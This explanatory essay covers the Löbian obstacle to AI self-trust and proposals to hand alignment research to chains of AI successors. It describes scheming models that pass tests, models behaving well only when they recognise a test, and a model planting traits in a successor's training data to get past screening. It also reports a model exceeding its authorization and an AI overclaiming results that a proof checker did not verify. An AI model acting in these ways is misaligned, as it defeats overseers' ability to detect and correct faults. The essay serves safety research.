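Suppose an AI operates a dam above a town. It opens a gate only after proving that opening it is safe for the town. Its proofs use a theory T, which consists of fixed assumptions about arithmetic, water and the dam, and rules for drawing conclusions from them. The AI could build a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule for opening gates but finds longer proofs. Researchers call agents that approve successors like themselves tiling agents, after identical tiles that repeat across a floor.

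The AI could examine every action the successor might take and prove each one safe, but then it would have done the successor's work itself. It needs a general statement instead:

For every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

An AI can't predict the specific actions of a successor smarter than itself, so in the theory of tiling agents, a successor's actions appear only in statements that begin with a phrase such as "for every action." The AI knows that the successor will take an action only if T, the formal theory the successor reasons in, proves that the action is safe. It still has to prove that any action T proves safe really is safe, which means proving that T is sound, at least about safety.

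The AI relies on T for every decision, but it uses T's conclusions one at a time. Proving that all of them are true is much harder. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a theorem of the logician Martin Löb stands in the way of such a proof. They named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

### How self-trust proves anything

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves A, then A is true," then T also proves A. So an AI that reasons in T can prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved that all its conclusions were true, it would prove every statement.

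Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation, which uses a sentence about itself. Let A be "opening every gate at once is safe," and suppose T proves that whatever it proves is true. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then A." (Logicians know how to build such sentences out of arithmetic.)

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, T proves A.
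2. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves A."
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves A, then A." Combined with the previous step, this gives "if T proves L, then A."
4. But that sentence is L. So T really does prove L, and no longer just by supposition.
5. By the first step, T proves A.

The derivation doesn't depend on any facts about the dam, so the same steps would prove that opening every gate is dangerous, or that 0 = 1. An AI whose theory let it approve its successor this way could approve anything else too.

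Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) gives an example of how badly the obstacle limits an agent that respects it. A machine builds a faster assistant that reasons from the same theory and reports when it has proved that some action is allowed. The machine can't act on the report, which establishes only that a proof exists. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it can already predict the result. If the proof is too long for the machine to check, the assistant's extra speed doesn't help.

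Programmers could tell the machine to treat "T proves that this is safe" as being as good as a proof that it is safe. Weaver accepts that this solves the assistant problem, but it doesn't extend to general statements. Suppose the machine has proved that, for every day n, T proves the dam safe on day n. It still can't conclude that the dam is safe every day. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can always take that last step:

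- Take any number g. Either g does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T, which T can confirm by calculation, or it does, in which case T proves everything.
- T can follow this argument. So T proves that, for every g, T proves "g does not encode a proof of a contradiction."
- If T could go on to conclude that no g encodes one, it would have proved its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent theory of this kind.

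The statement that an AI must prove about its successor is also a general one, covering more actions than anyone could check.

### Weaker theories for each successor

A theory can't prove itself sound, but a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. Let T1 be the original theory T0 plus the assumption that T0 is sound, T2 be T1 plus the assumption that T1 is sound, and so on. An AI that reasons from T100 can approve a successor that reasons from T99, which can approve one that reasons from T98. The hundredth successor reasons from T0 and can't approve a successor that also reasons from T0.

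Programmers could start with T1,000,000, but they would have to guess how many successors the AI will have. An AI that revises its own code a thousand times a day would use up a million theories in less than three years. Each version would also have fewer assumptions to reason from than the last, so the AI would get worse in one respect as it improved in others.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an infinite sequence of theories, U0, U1, U2 and so on. Each theory Un assumes that the next theory is sound if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics. A computer can check this condition for any particular n, so U0 proves U1 sound, U1 proves U2 sound, and this continues forever.

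The drawback is that every theory in the sequence also proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. If one of these theories were compatible with ZFC being consistent, the condition would hold for every n at once. The theory could then be used to prove that the whole sequence, itself included, is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

An AI's false belief about set theory can leave a dam unrepaired. Suppose the AI believes that ZFC is inconsistent, and its successor plans to repair a leaking gate as soon as it has finished searching for a contradiction in ZFC. From its belief, the AI can prove that the search will end and that the successor will then repair the gate. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the successor never repairs the gate.

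### The procrastination paradox

The leaking gate is an example of the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts its successor without grounds. The standard illustration is the procrastination paradox. An AI has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. Suppose all the versions use the same theory, and that theory lets them trust one another's proofs.

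Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it, having proved that a later version will press it. Today's version trusts that proof, so it concludes that some later version will press the button and that it doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

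Löb's theorem implies that a theory that allows this reasoning is inconsistent. The mistake is easier to see in the story, where every version relies on the next and none has any evidence about the button itself.

A deadline solves the problem. If day 30 is the last chance to press the button, the version running that day can't leave the job to a successor, so it presses the button, and earlier versions have good reason to rely on it. The sequence T100, T99 and so on is well grounded in the same way because it has a last member, but this also means it runs out. An agent that wants to keep approving successors indefinitely can't use a sequence with a last member, so something else has to stop its trust from becoming circular.

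### Acting on what can be justified

Weaver's own solution distinguishes proof from assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver constructs a system that can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and proposes allowing a machine to act on any sentence it has shown to be assertible. The machine can then rely on its assistant without checking every line.

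To avoid Löb's theorem, Weaver's system must not include a general rule that assertible sentences are true, or assume that every sentence either is assertible or isn't. The system can prove that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false, and adding either principle would then lead to a contradiction.

Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, his system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. The machine is then right to trust its assistant, but it can't prove this. Someone outside the system has to supply the belief that the original theory is true. Few people would hesitate to believe this of a theory of arithmetic, but more would hesitate over a theory of how a river behaves in a flood.

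### From proof to belief

An agent doesn't have to deal in mathematical proofs to run into Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that the theorem applies to beliefs as well, if the agent

- can form sentences about its own beliefs,
- believes whatever follows from its beliefs,
- believes that it believes something whenever it does, and
- believes every theorem of its own logic.

The standard logic of belief satisfies all of these and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent then believes that it does not believe any contradiction. An "if" statement holds automatically when its first half is false, so the agent also believes that if it believes a given contradiction, that contradiction is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes the contradiction, which the added condition rules out. Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics that avoid this by relaxing the usual axioms. Any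 such repair makes the agent less idealized in some respect. For example, it might sometimes believe something without believing that it does.

Reasoning with probabilities is another way to avoid the problem that Löb's theorem creates. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed how an agent could have almost exact beliefs about its own probabilities.

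The word "almost" is needed because an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself on some sentences. One example is "my probability for this sentence is below 50%." If the agent gave it 40% and knew that it did, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it gave 60%, it would know that the sentence was false and should give it 0%. The agent stays consistent by giving the sentence 50% while being unsure whether its own probability is very slightly lower.

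Christiano and his colleagues proved that such probabilities exist, but Demski and colleagues note that computing them isn't feasible. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski 2024) explains that a related tool, the reflective oracle, assumes a kind of "prophecy," in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. This defect matters more here, because an AI with that power could trust its successor simply by foreseeing everything it would do. Reflective oracles therefore don't explain how an AI could trust a successor whose behavior it can't predict.

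### Self-trust in logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets an agent that can't look ahead assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to work them out. For example, a logical inductor that can't yet calculate a very distant digit of π eventually learns to assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7.

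The method resembles a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the inductor's probability. Simple programs trade the shares, and the inductor sets its prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs because it rules out endless profits for traders. Suppose it regularly gave statements a probability of only 60% in cases where its own price next week would be above 90%. A trader could repeatedly bet on the statements in just those cases, paying 60 cents for what would soon be worth more than 90. To prevent this, the inductor's present probability in those cases has to rise to about 90%, so it defers to next week's beliefs before computing them.

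Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this trust, because it is approximate and the inductor acquires it gradually. But nothing guarantees that the inductor will have acquired it by a particular time. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A developer would want to know whether the trust is justified in the system about to run, which a long-run guarantee doesn't establish.

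The guarantee also concerns beliefs, but approving a successor is a decision, which requires the agent to trust its future beliefs conditional on each action it might take. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) assumes this conditional trust, though the paper calls that assumption "emphatically false in general" and plausible only in a special case. Demski mentions only a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, in which the agent comes to trust its own choices over a fixed number of steps.

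### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other in certain ways, it would not prefer to. The definition covers an AI and its successor, people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI deciding whether to leave human decisions alone, which is part of corrigibility.

Many agents don't even trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it expects the bet, it therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand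 so that it will pay. Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Their main theorem is about an updateless agent that knows the rule its later self will use to choose, but not what that self will choose. Suppose the dam's AI can fix tomorrow's gate setting today or leave the choice until tomorrow. Fixing the gates half open has an expected utility of 7. Tomorrow it will pick the setting with the highest expected utility, and half open is one of the options, so waiting is worth at least 7. The same reasoning applies to every other setting. The AI therefore never strictly prefers to fix the setting today, and it can work this out without predicting tomorrow's choice.

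The result depends on strong assumptions. A modification can change only one later choice and can't set off further modifications. The environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also be as sure of the value of its later choice as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this last assumption comes close to violating the principle they set out to respect.

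Without that last assumption, the AI may choose to restrict its later options. Suppose it gives itself a 60% chance of finding the best setting tomorrow, worth 10, and a 40% chance of mistakenly choosing one worth 0. Leaving the choice open is now worth only 6, so it fixes the gates half open. The theorem in effect assumes that the successor is competent, which is one of the things anyone in this position would want to check.

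*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the assumption with learning. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, it can never expect to gain more than ε by modifying itself. As it learns, its errors shrink, and its average incentive to modify itself tends to zero. However, the average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops lapsing. An agent that lapsed on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would lapse only six times in the first million rounds. The argument also needs either a further assumption about how the agent's choices are related or an agent that explores by trying actions to see what they do. Exploring widely could be dangerous if the agent operates a dam, for example.

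Demski's work has since moved somewhat closer to real AI development. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work. But updateless agents need starting beliefs by which to judge every later decision, which Demski (2026) calls a real drawback of the theory in *coherent care*. This drawback is serious for a logical inductor because its starting beliefs are arbitrary.

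Demski's most recent work sets updateless agents aside. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski (2026) describes how he and Anson Berns use one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and ask when the first should defer to the second. This is much closer to the question developers face. The results are preliminary, and Demski lists large gaps between the model and reality. The model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, for instance, and covers only what an AI should be trained to pursue, not whether training would produce an AI that pursues it.

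Claude did much of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, a proof-checking language. Several times, Demski found big gaps between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified. He doesn't yet trust the reasoning enough to publish it without checking it himself, so he is slowly working through the arguments.

### Whether the obstacle matters for trained networks

A practical developer may find all this irrelevant. Companies rely on tests, monitoring and the record of earlier models, and don't require a proof before they train the next one. A trained network also contains nothing like the theory T. It has no fixed axioms, and its beliefs don't include everything that follows from them, so it doesn't meet the conditions for Löb's theorem.

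This objection is right about the theorem. A language model that recommends a bad successor will not do so because its arithmetic is inconsistent. Demski more or less concedes this in the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*. He writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough and considers trying to prove every action safe a worse way to think about safety.

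But evidence can be circular too. Suppose a model grades its successor by standards it learned in training and reports that the successor is reliable. If those standards are flawed, the two models probably share the flaw, and the report is weak evidence. Löb's theorem rules out the exact form of this mistake, in which a theory's own approval is the only evidence for the theory. In a counterpart to the procrastination paradox, each version of an AI might postpone a difficult safety check because its successor will be able to do it better. This reasoning is sensible once, but if every version accepts it, no version does the check. The remedy is again a deadline after which no version may postpone the check.

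Demski gives a further reason not to rely on track records alone. In his research description on *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, he argues that observations of intelligent agents generalize less well than other observations because such agents can break an otherwise robust pattern, often on purpose. For example, a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. He wants developers to state their assumptions and explain how their conclusion follows from them. He doesn't ask for absolute proof of safety, which he considers impossible.

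A system can also use proofs without meeting the obstacle if its proof checker never changes. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to each modification. If the same checker examines every proof, it never has to trust the modified program's reasoning, just as Weaver's machine did not have to trust an assistant whose proofs it read in full. Computers check proofs quickly, so this is now far more practical than it sounds. But the system can then improve everything except the checker and the theory behind it, and the proofs cover only properties that someone has managed to specify.

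A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested something similar for learning systems, where the top level stays fixed and everything below it can improve freely. Demski doubted that this would work for systems whose algorithms nobody understands. Such a system might contain agents with their own views about self-improvement, and developers don't know how to rule that out.

His doubt also applies to the tiling results. An agent that relies on them doesn't have to list its successor's actions, but it must know how the successor chooses them. Deep Blue's programmers knew this because they had written the search, but the developers of a language model haven't written anything comparable. To trust a successor in the way these theorems describe, the developers would need a property prediction, namely that whatever the successor does, it will choose by a particular rule and toward a particular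 goal. The theorems assume this prediction, so the developers would have to get it from the successor's internal workings or its behavior.

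## Handing alignment to a chain of AI successors

To use the tiling results, developers would have to know how every later system makes its choices. A more practical plan is to judge only one system at a time. Developers build an AI slightly more capable than those they already understand, check that it is safe, and have it help them judge the next one, which then helps with the one after that. A family firm can survive for a century this way, even though its founder can't judge whoever will run it in 80 years. She only has to judge her daughter, who will later choose her own successor.

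At each step, people need to forecast only the next system, over a gap small enough for forecasts to work. But the next system must also be fit to judge its successor. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a safety assessment of an AI that will do alignment research must cover whether people can rely on that research to assess the next generation.

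Companies have already started to hand over research to AI. Bowkis and colleagues describe how people still devise the measures of alignment, but AI agents now work to raise scores on them. The researchers expect agents to eventually devise the measures too, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

### The case for handing over

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Joshua Clymer argues that AI safety researchers like him should aim to replace themselves with AI. He asks whether this would be safer than keeping people in charge, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms. People make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms, and their oversight can become a formality. If AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, someone who approves them all in an eight-hour shift has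 less than three seconds per task.

Clymer would hand alignment work over to an AI once it is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. To test its capability, developers could leave recent safety research out of its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish. Clymer argues that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well at work if the tests resemble the work and the AI isn't faking good behavior. But the work may amount to years of human research, which is too much to reproduce in a test.

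His answer is to lengthen the work gradually. For example, he imagines an AI that simulates a particular researcher working for three months. That AI helps create and check a simulation of six months' work, which then helps with one of twelve months, and so on up to decades. Each simulation differs only slightly from the last, so the main thing to rule out is that the new one is faking. The AIs also need to fail in different ways, because one persuasive bad idea could mislead every copy of the same model.

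Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AIs do the work of making AI more capable while people do the work of making it safe, the people will probably run out of time. Partly for this reason, he wants an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could build this research AI first and use its help. People who could never build a safe superintelligence on their own might still be able to build the research AI.

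Carlsmith sets three conditions:

- People can evaluate the research.
- The AIs are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, or people can safely get good research out of them anyway.
- Developers put in enough time, data, computing power and staff.

He is most optimistic about evaluating experiments and mathematics. He is less optimistic about conceptual questions, such as what an experiment on today's models implies about much smarter ones, because people can do little more than think about them. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

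A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay objected that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Capability progress shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and researchers can recover from a failure and try again, while alignment progress depends on fallible human judgment. Carlsmith partly anticipates this objection. He expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they need it to automate other fields too, but he acknowledges that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

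### Whether errors accumulate or die out

A long chain can fail even if each handover is reliable. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, and no later AI restores alignment once it is lost. The chance that alignment survives ten handovers is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Over a hundred handovers, it falls to about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each handover would need to succeed 99.9% of the time.

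The outlook is better if each AI corrects some of the faults it inherits. Let e be the number of situations in 1,000 in which an AI acts against its developers' wishes. Each generation removes a fraction r of its predecessor's faults and adds a new ones, so

next e = (1 − r) × e + a.

The number stops changing when each generation removes as many faults as it adds. This happens when r × e = a, or e = a/r. If each generation removes a fifth of the faults and adds one, the number settles at 1/0.2 = 5, wherever it started:

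| Handovers | Chance that alignment survives, at 0.99 each | Faults with correction, starting from 0 | Faults with correction, starting from 20 | Faults without correction, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Clymer compares the self-correcting case to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small push. He says he doesn't know whether real AIs would behave like this.

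### Christiano's basin

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect a chain of AI successors to correct its own errors. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any flaws in those preferences. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want the next version to understand them better. Developers would therefore only have to start within what Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction," where later systems would correct the errors of earlier ones.

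Christiano expects corrigibility to survive growing capability because it takes little insight to predict that people don't want their AI to mislead them, and a smarter AI should predict this more reliably. But an AI can know what its overseer would object to and do it anyway, so he proposes building AIs whose choices are driven by the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for staying in control. Whether training reliably produces such an AI is a separate problem, and he grants that corrigibility learned in training doesn't protect against failures of that training. He thought developers could already write code reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably," but a developer who has to justify going ahead needs to know that the code solves it.

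In the model above, Christiano's claim means that r is greater than zero for corrigible systems. A positive r alone doesn't make the chain safe. Five faults in 1,000 may be tolerable if they are all clumsy emails, but not if one is an attempt to escape.

A large error could also push a system out of the basin. Suppose AIs correct inherited faults only while there are fewer than eight. A chain that has settled at five stays there despite the usual new fault in each generation. But if one handover adds four extra faults, the number rises to nine, and later generations add more without correcting any. If each handover has a 1% chance of an error that large, the chance of getting through a hundred handovers without one is again only 37%. The risk of a large error therefore compounds even when self-correction keeps small ones from accumulating. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to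 an AI's mind could take it out of the basin, and says that developers must design systems whose likely successors stay inside it.

### Faults that no test reveals

People can deliberately correct only the flaws they notice or anticipate. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that testing and fixing will quickly remove the visible flaws and then stop helping, leaving the most important ones in place.

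He compares the developers to people building a new kind of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. They can soon fix leaks and drag. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so most of the difficulty is working out how the ocean differs from the lake. Shipbuilders can estimate the force of the waves and test each part against it. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. For example, an AI might behave well because it seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines. If the AI gets smarter and the imagined overseer doesn't, it will easily win that approval for almost anything.

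Suppose that tests can reveal nine-tenths of the new faults in the earlier model and miss the rest. The number of visible faults settles at 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The number of hidden faults grows by 0.1 per generation and reaches five after 50 handovers, more than the number of visible ones. Throughout the later generations, the tests would show a stable chain while hidden faults continued to accumulate.

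A corrigible AI might warn its developers about its hidden faults. Gillen replies that the AI, like its developers, would mostly be guessing about its future behavior. Developers could also go through the changes slowly, testing and retraining the AI as it learns. Gillen doubts this would help much, because an AI that came to prefer being less corrigible would by then be smart enough to pass the tests.

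Gillen concludes that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. He bases his estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every available test, and admits that he may overstate the risk by imagining implausible ones. His argument is a good reason not to conclude from a clean record that a chain is correcting itself, but it doesn't establish how many hidden faults real training adds.

Developers may be able to detect a fault without being able to remove it. In the discussion of Clymer's essay, one commenter argued that training against detected scheming would probably produce a better schemer. Another suggested using the detector only to reject models, then training new ones by different methods. Suppose half of all training methods produce schemers, and the detector catches 90% of schemers with no false alarms. Of every 100 models, 50 honest ones and five schemers would pass, so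 about 9% of the models that pass would be schemers. That is much lower than the original 50%, but still high for a single handover in a long chain.

### Safety research that looks right but is wrong

A chain can also fail without any scheming. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that well-meaning AI researchers could convince people that a dangerous successor is safe. They imagine a series of AIs in which Agent N helps people to assess Agent N+1:

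1. Before deploying Agent N+1, people need an accurate estimate of the probability that it is scheming.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, or people will combine correct results in the wrong way.
4. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot than those in human research.
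5. People can't rely on later experience to correct the errors, because they may already have deployed a dangerous AI.
6. So AIs must do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The second premise is true of at least some alignment research. Since nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm, researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and small models deliberately made to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the results apply to Agent N+1. Carlsmith could reply that the experiments are ordinary science, which people evaluate well. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments involve judgment calls, such as which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what an agent did.

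The third premise makes it easy to mistake studies that share an assumption for independent evidence. Suppose Agent N+1 is equally likely to be scheming or not, and it passes ten studies, each of which a schemer would be half as likely to pass as an honest agent. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 2^10 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AIs think, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a schemer would pass all ten as easily as an honest agent. The risk is then about 9%, and another hundred studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

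Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more research than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

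Clymer would reply that human research has errors too, and that AI research should be judged by whether it has more. That is a fair standard for choosing who should do the research, but even the better research may not be good enough to justify building the next system.

The fifth premise holds for scheming, because a capable schemer would try to prevent experience from correcting mistaken expectations about it. The premise doesn't hold for every kind of misalignment. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults after training it and before releasing it, so in that case experience corrected a mistaken expectation.

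In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. If they reward arguments that sound right to them, the AI will learn to exploit their blind spots. Clymer answered that he expects developers to train AIs mainly on tasks with checkable answers, with some help from scalable oversight. This assumes that skill and honesty on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can rely on this only if they can predict how the AI will generalize or can evaluate the harder tasks. They doubt that debate and similar methods can yet provide that evaluation, because these methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

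Some of this can be measured. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team tell an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team finds would give a rough estimate of r for known kinds of error. Researchers could also have AIs continue a project that people have already finished, but too recently for the results to be in the AIs' training data, and compare the AIs' conclusions with what people found.

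### Traits passed on through training data

An AI that writes training data for its successor can pass on traits without anyone noticing, including the AI itself. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in the right format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The original named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. Numbers from a misaligned model also made a copy misaligned, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

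The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model. Developers can therefore largely prevent it by generating the data with a model built from a different base. But a company that makes successive versions from one base model would not have that protection, and a reviewer would see only numbers even after reading every line of the data.

A model might also deliberately plant a trait in its successor through the training data it writes. Developers could screen that data for anything harmful, but passing the screen is weak evidence of safety if the model might be trying to get past it.

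### Smaller steps, delay and stopping

Developers could stay within what they can forecast instead of trying to forecast further ahead. They could make each new system a smaller step from the last, wait until their methods improve, or stop.

Smaller steps help only if they reduce risk by more than the extra handovers add. Suppose a developer plans 100 handovers with a 1% risk each, and instead covers the same distance in 200 steps of half the size:

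| Effect of halving the step | Risk per handover | Chance of getting through all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls to a quarter | 0.25% | 61% |
| Risk falls by half | 0.5% | 37%, as before |
| Risk stays the same | 1% | 13% |

Clymer's case for gradual handovers works only if something like the first row is true. The last row could apply if the main danger is a mistake that can happen in any training run, such as using contaminated data. Nobody has measured which row is most accurate.

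OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although Gangwar notes that the company had released two other GPT-6 models only the week before. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain said the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. A model can thus improve in one respect and get worse in another, and a single count of faults would not show this.

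A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally, perhaps to help build its successor. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes a debate among staff over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think the companies should stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

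If one company stops while its rivals continue, it loses customers and influence, and the most capable AI may come from a less careful developer. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, but the call doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important but doubts that the world will manage a long global pause. This doubt is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research, which could make better use of a short pause.

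A company acting alone can still avoid the harm its own next system would do. Its decision also gives other companies and governments a reason to look at what it found.

Even developers who are willing to stop may not know when to. They can check a forecast only after the successor has acted, so the first clear sign that they have passed the prediction horizon will come from a system that is already beyond it. They can go back if the step was small and the failure is recoverable. But one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick people. Such a model could behave as forecast in every test, giving the developers no reason to stop.

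Developers could instead set a limit in advance, for example by refusing to train any system whose safety case depends on a kind of forecast they have never tested. This limit would sometimes stop them from building systems that would have been safe, so it would be harder to keep while rivals continue. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could help by producing evidence of danger that persuades others to slow down. People can accept such evidence even from an AI they don't trust. If the AI finds a way to make a model evade its monitors, they can repeat the experiment themselves, though no single experiment could show that the model will never evade them.
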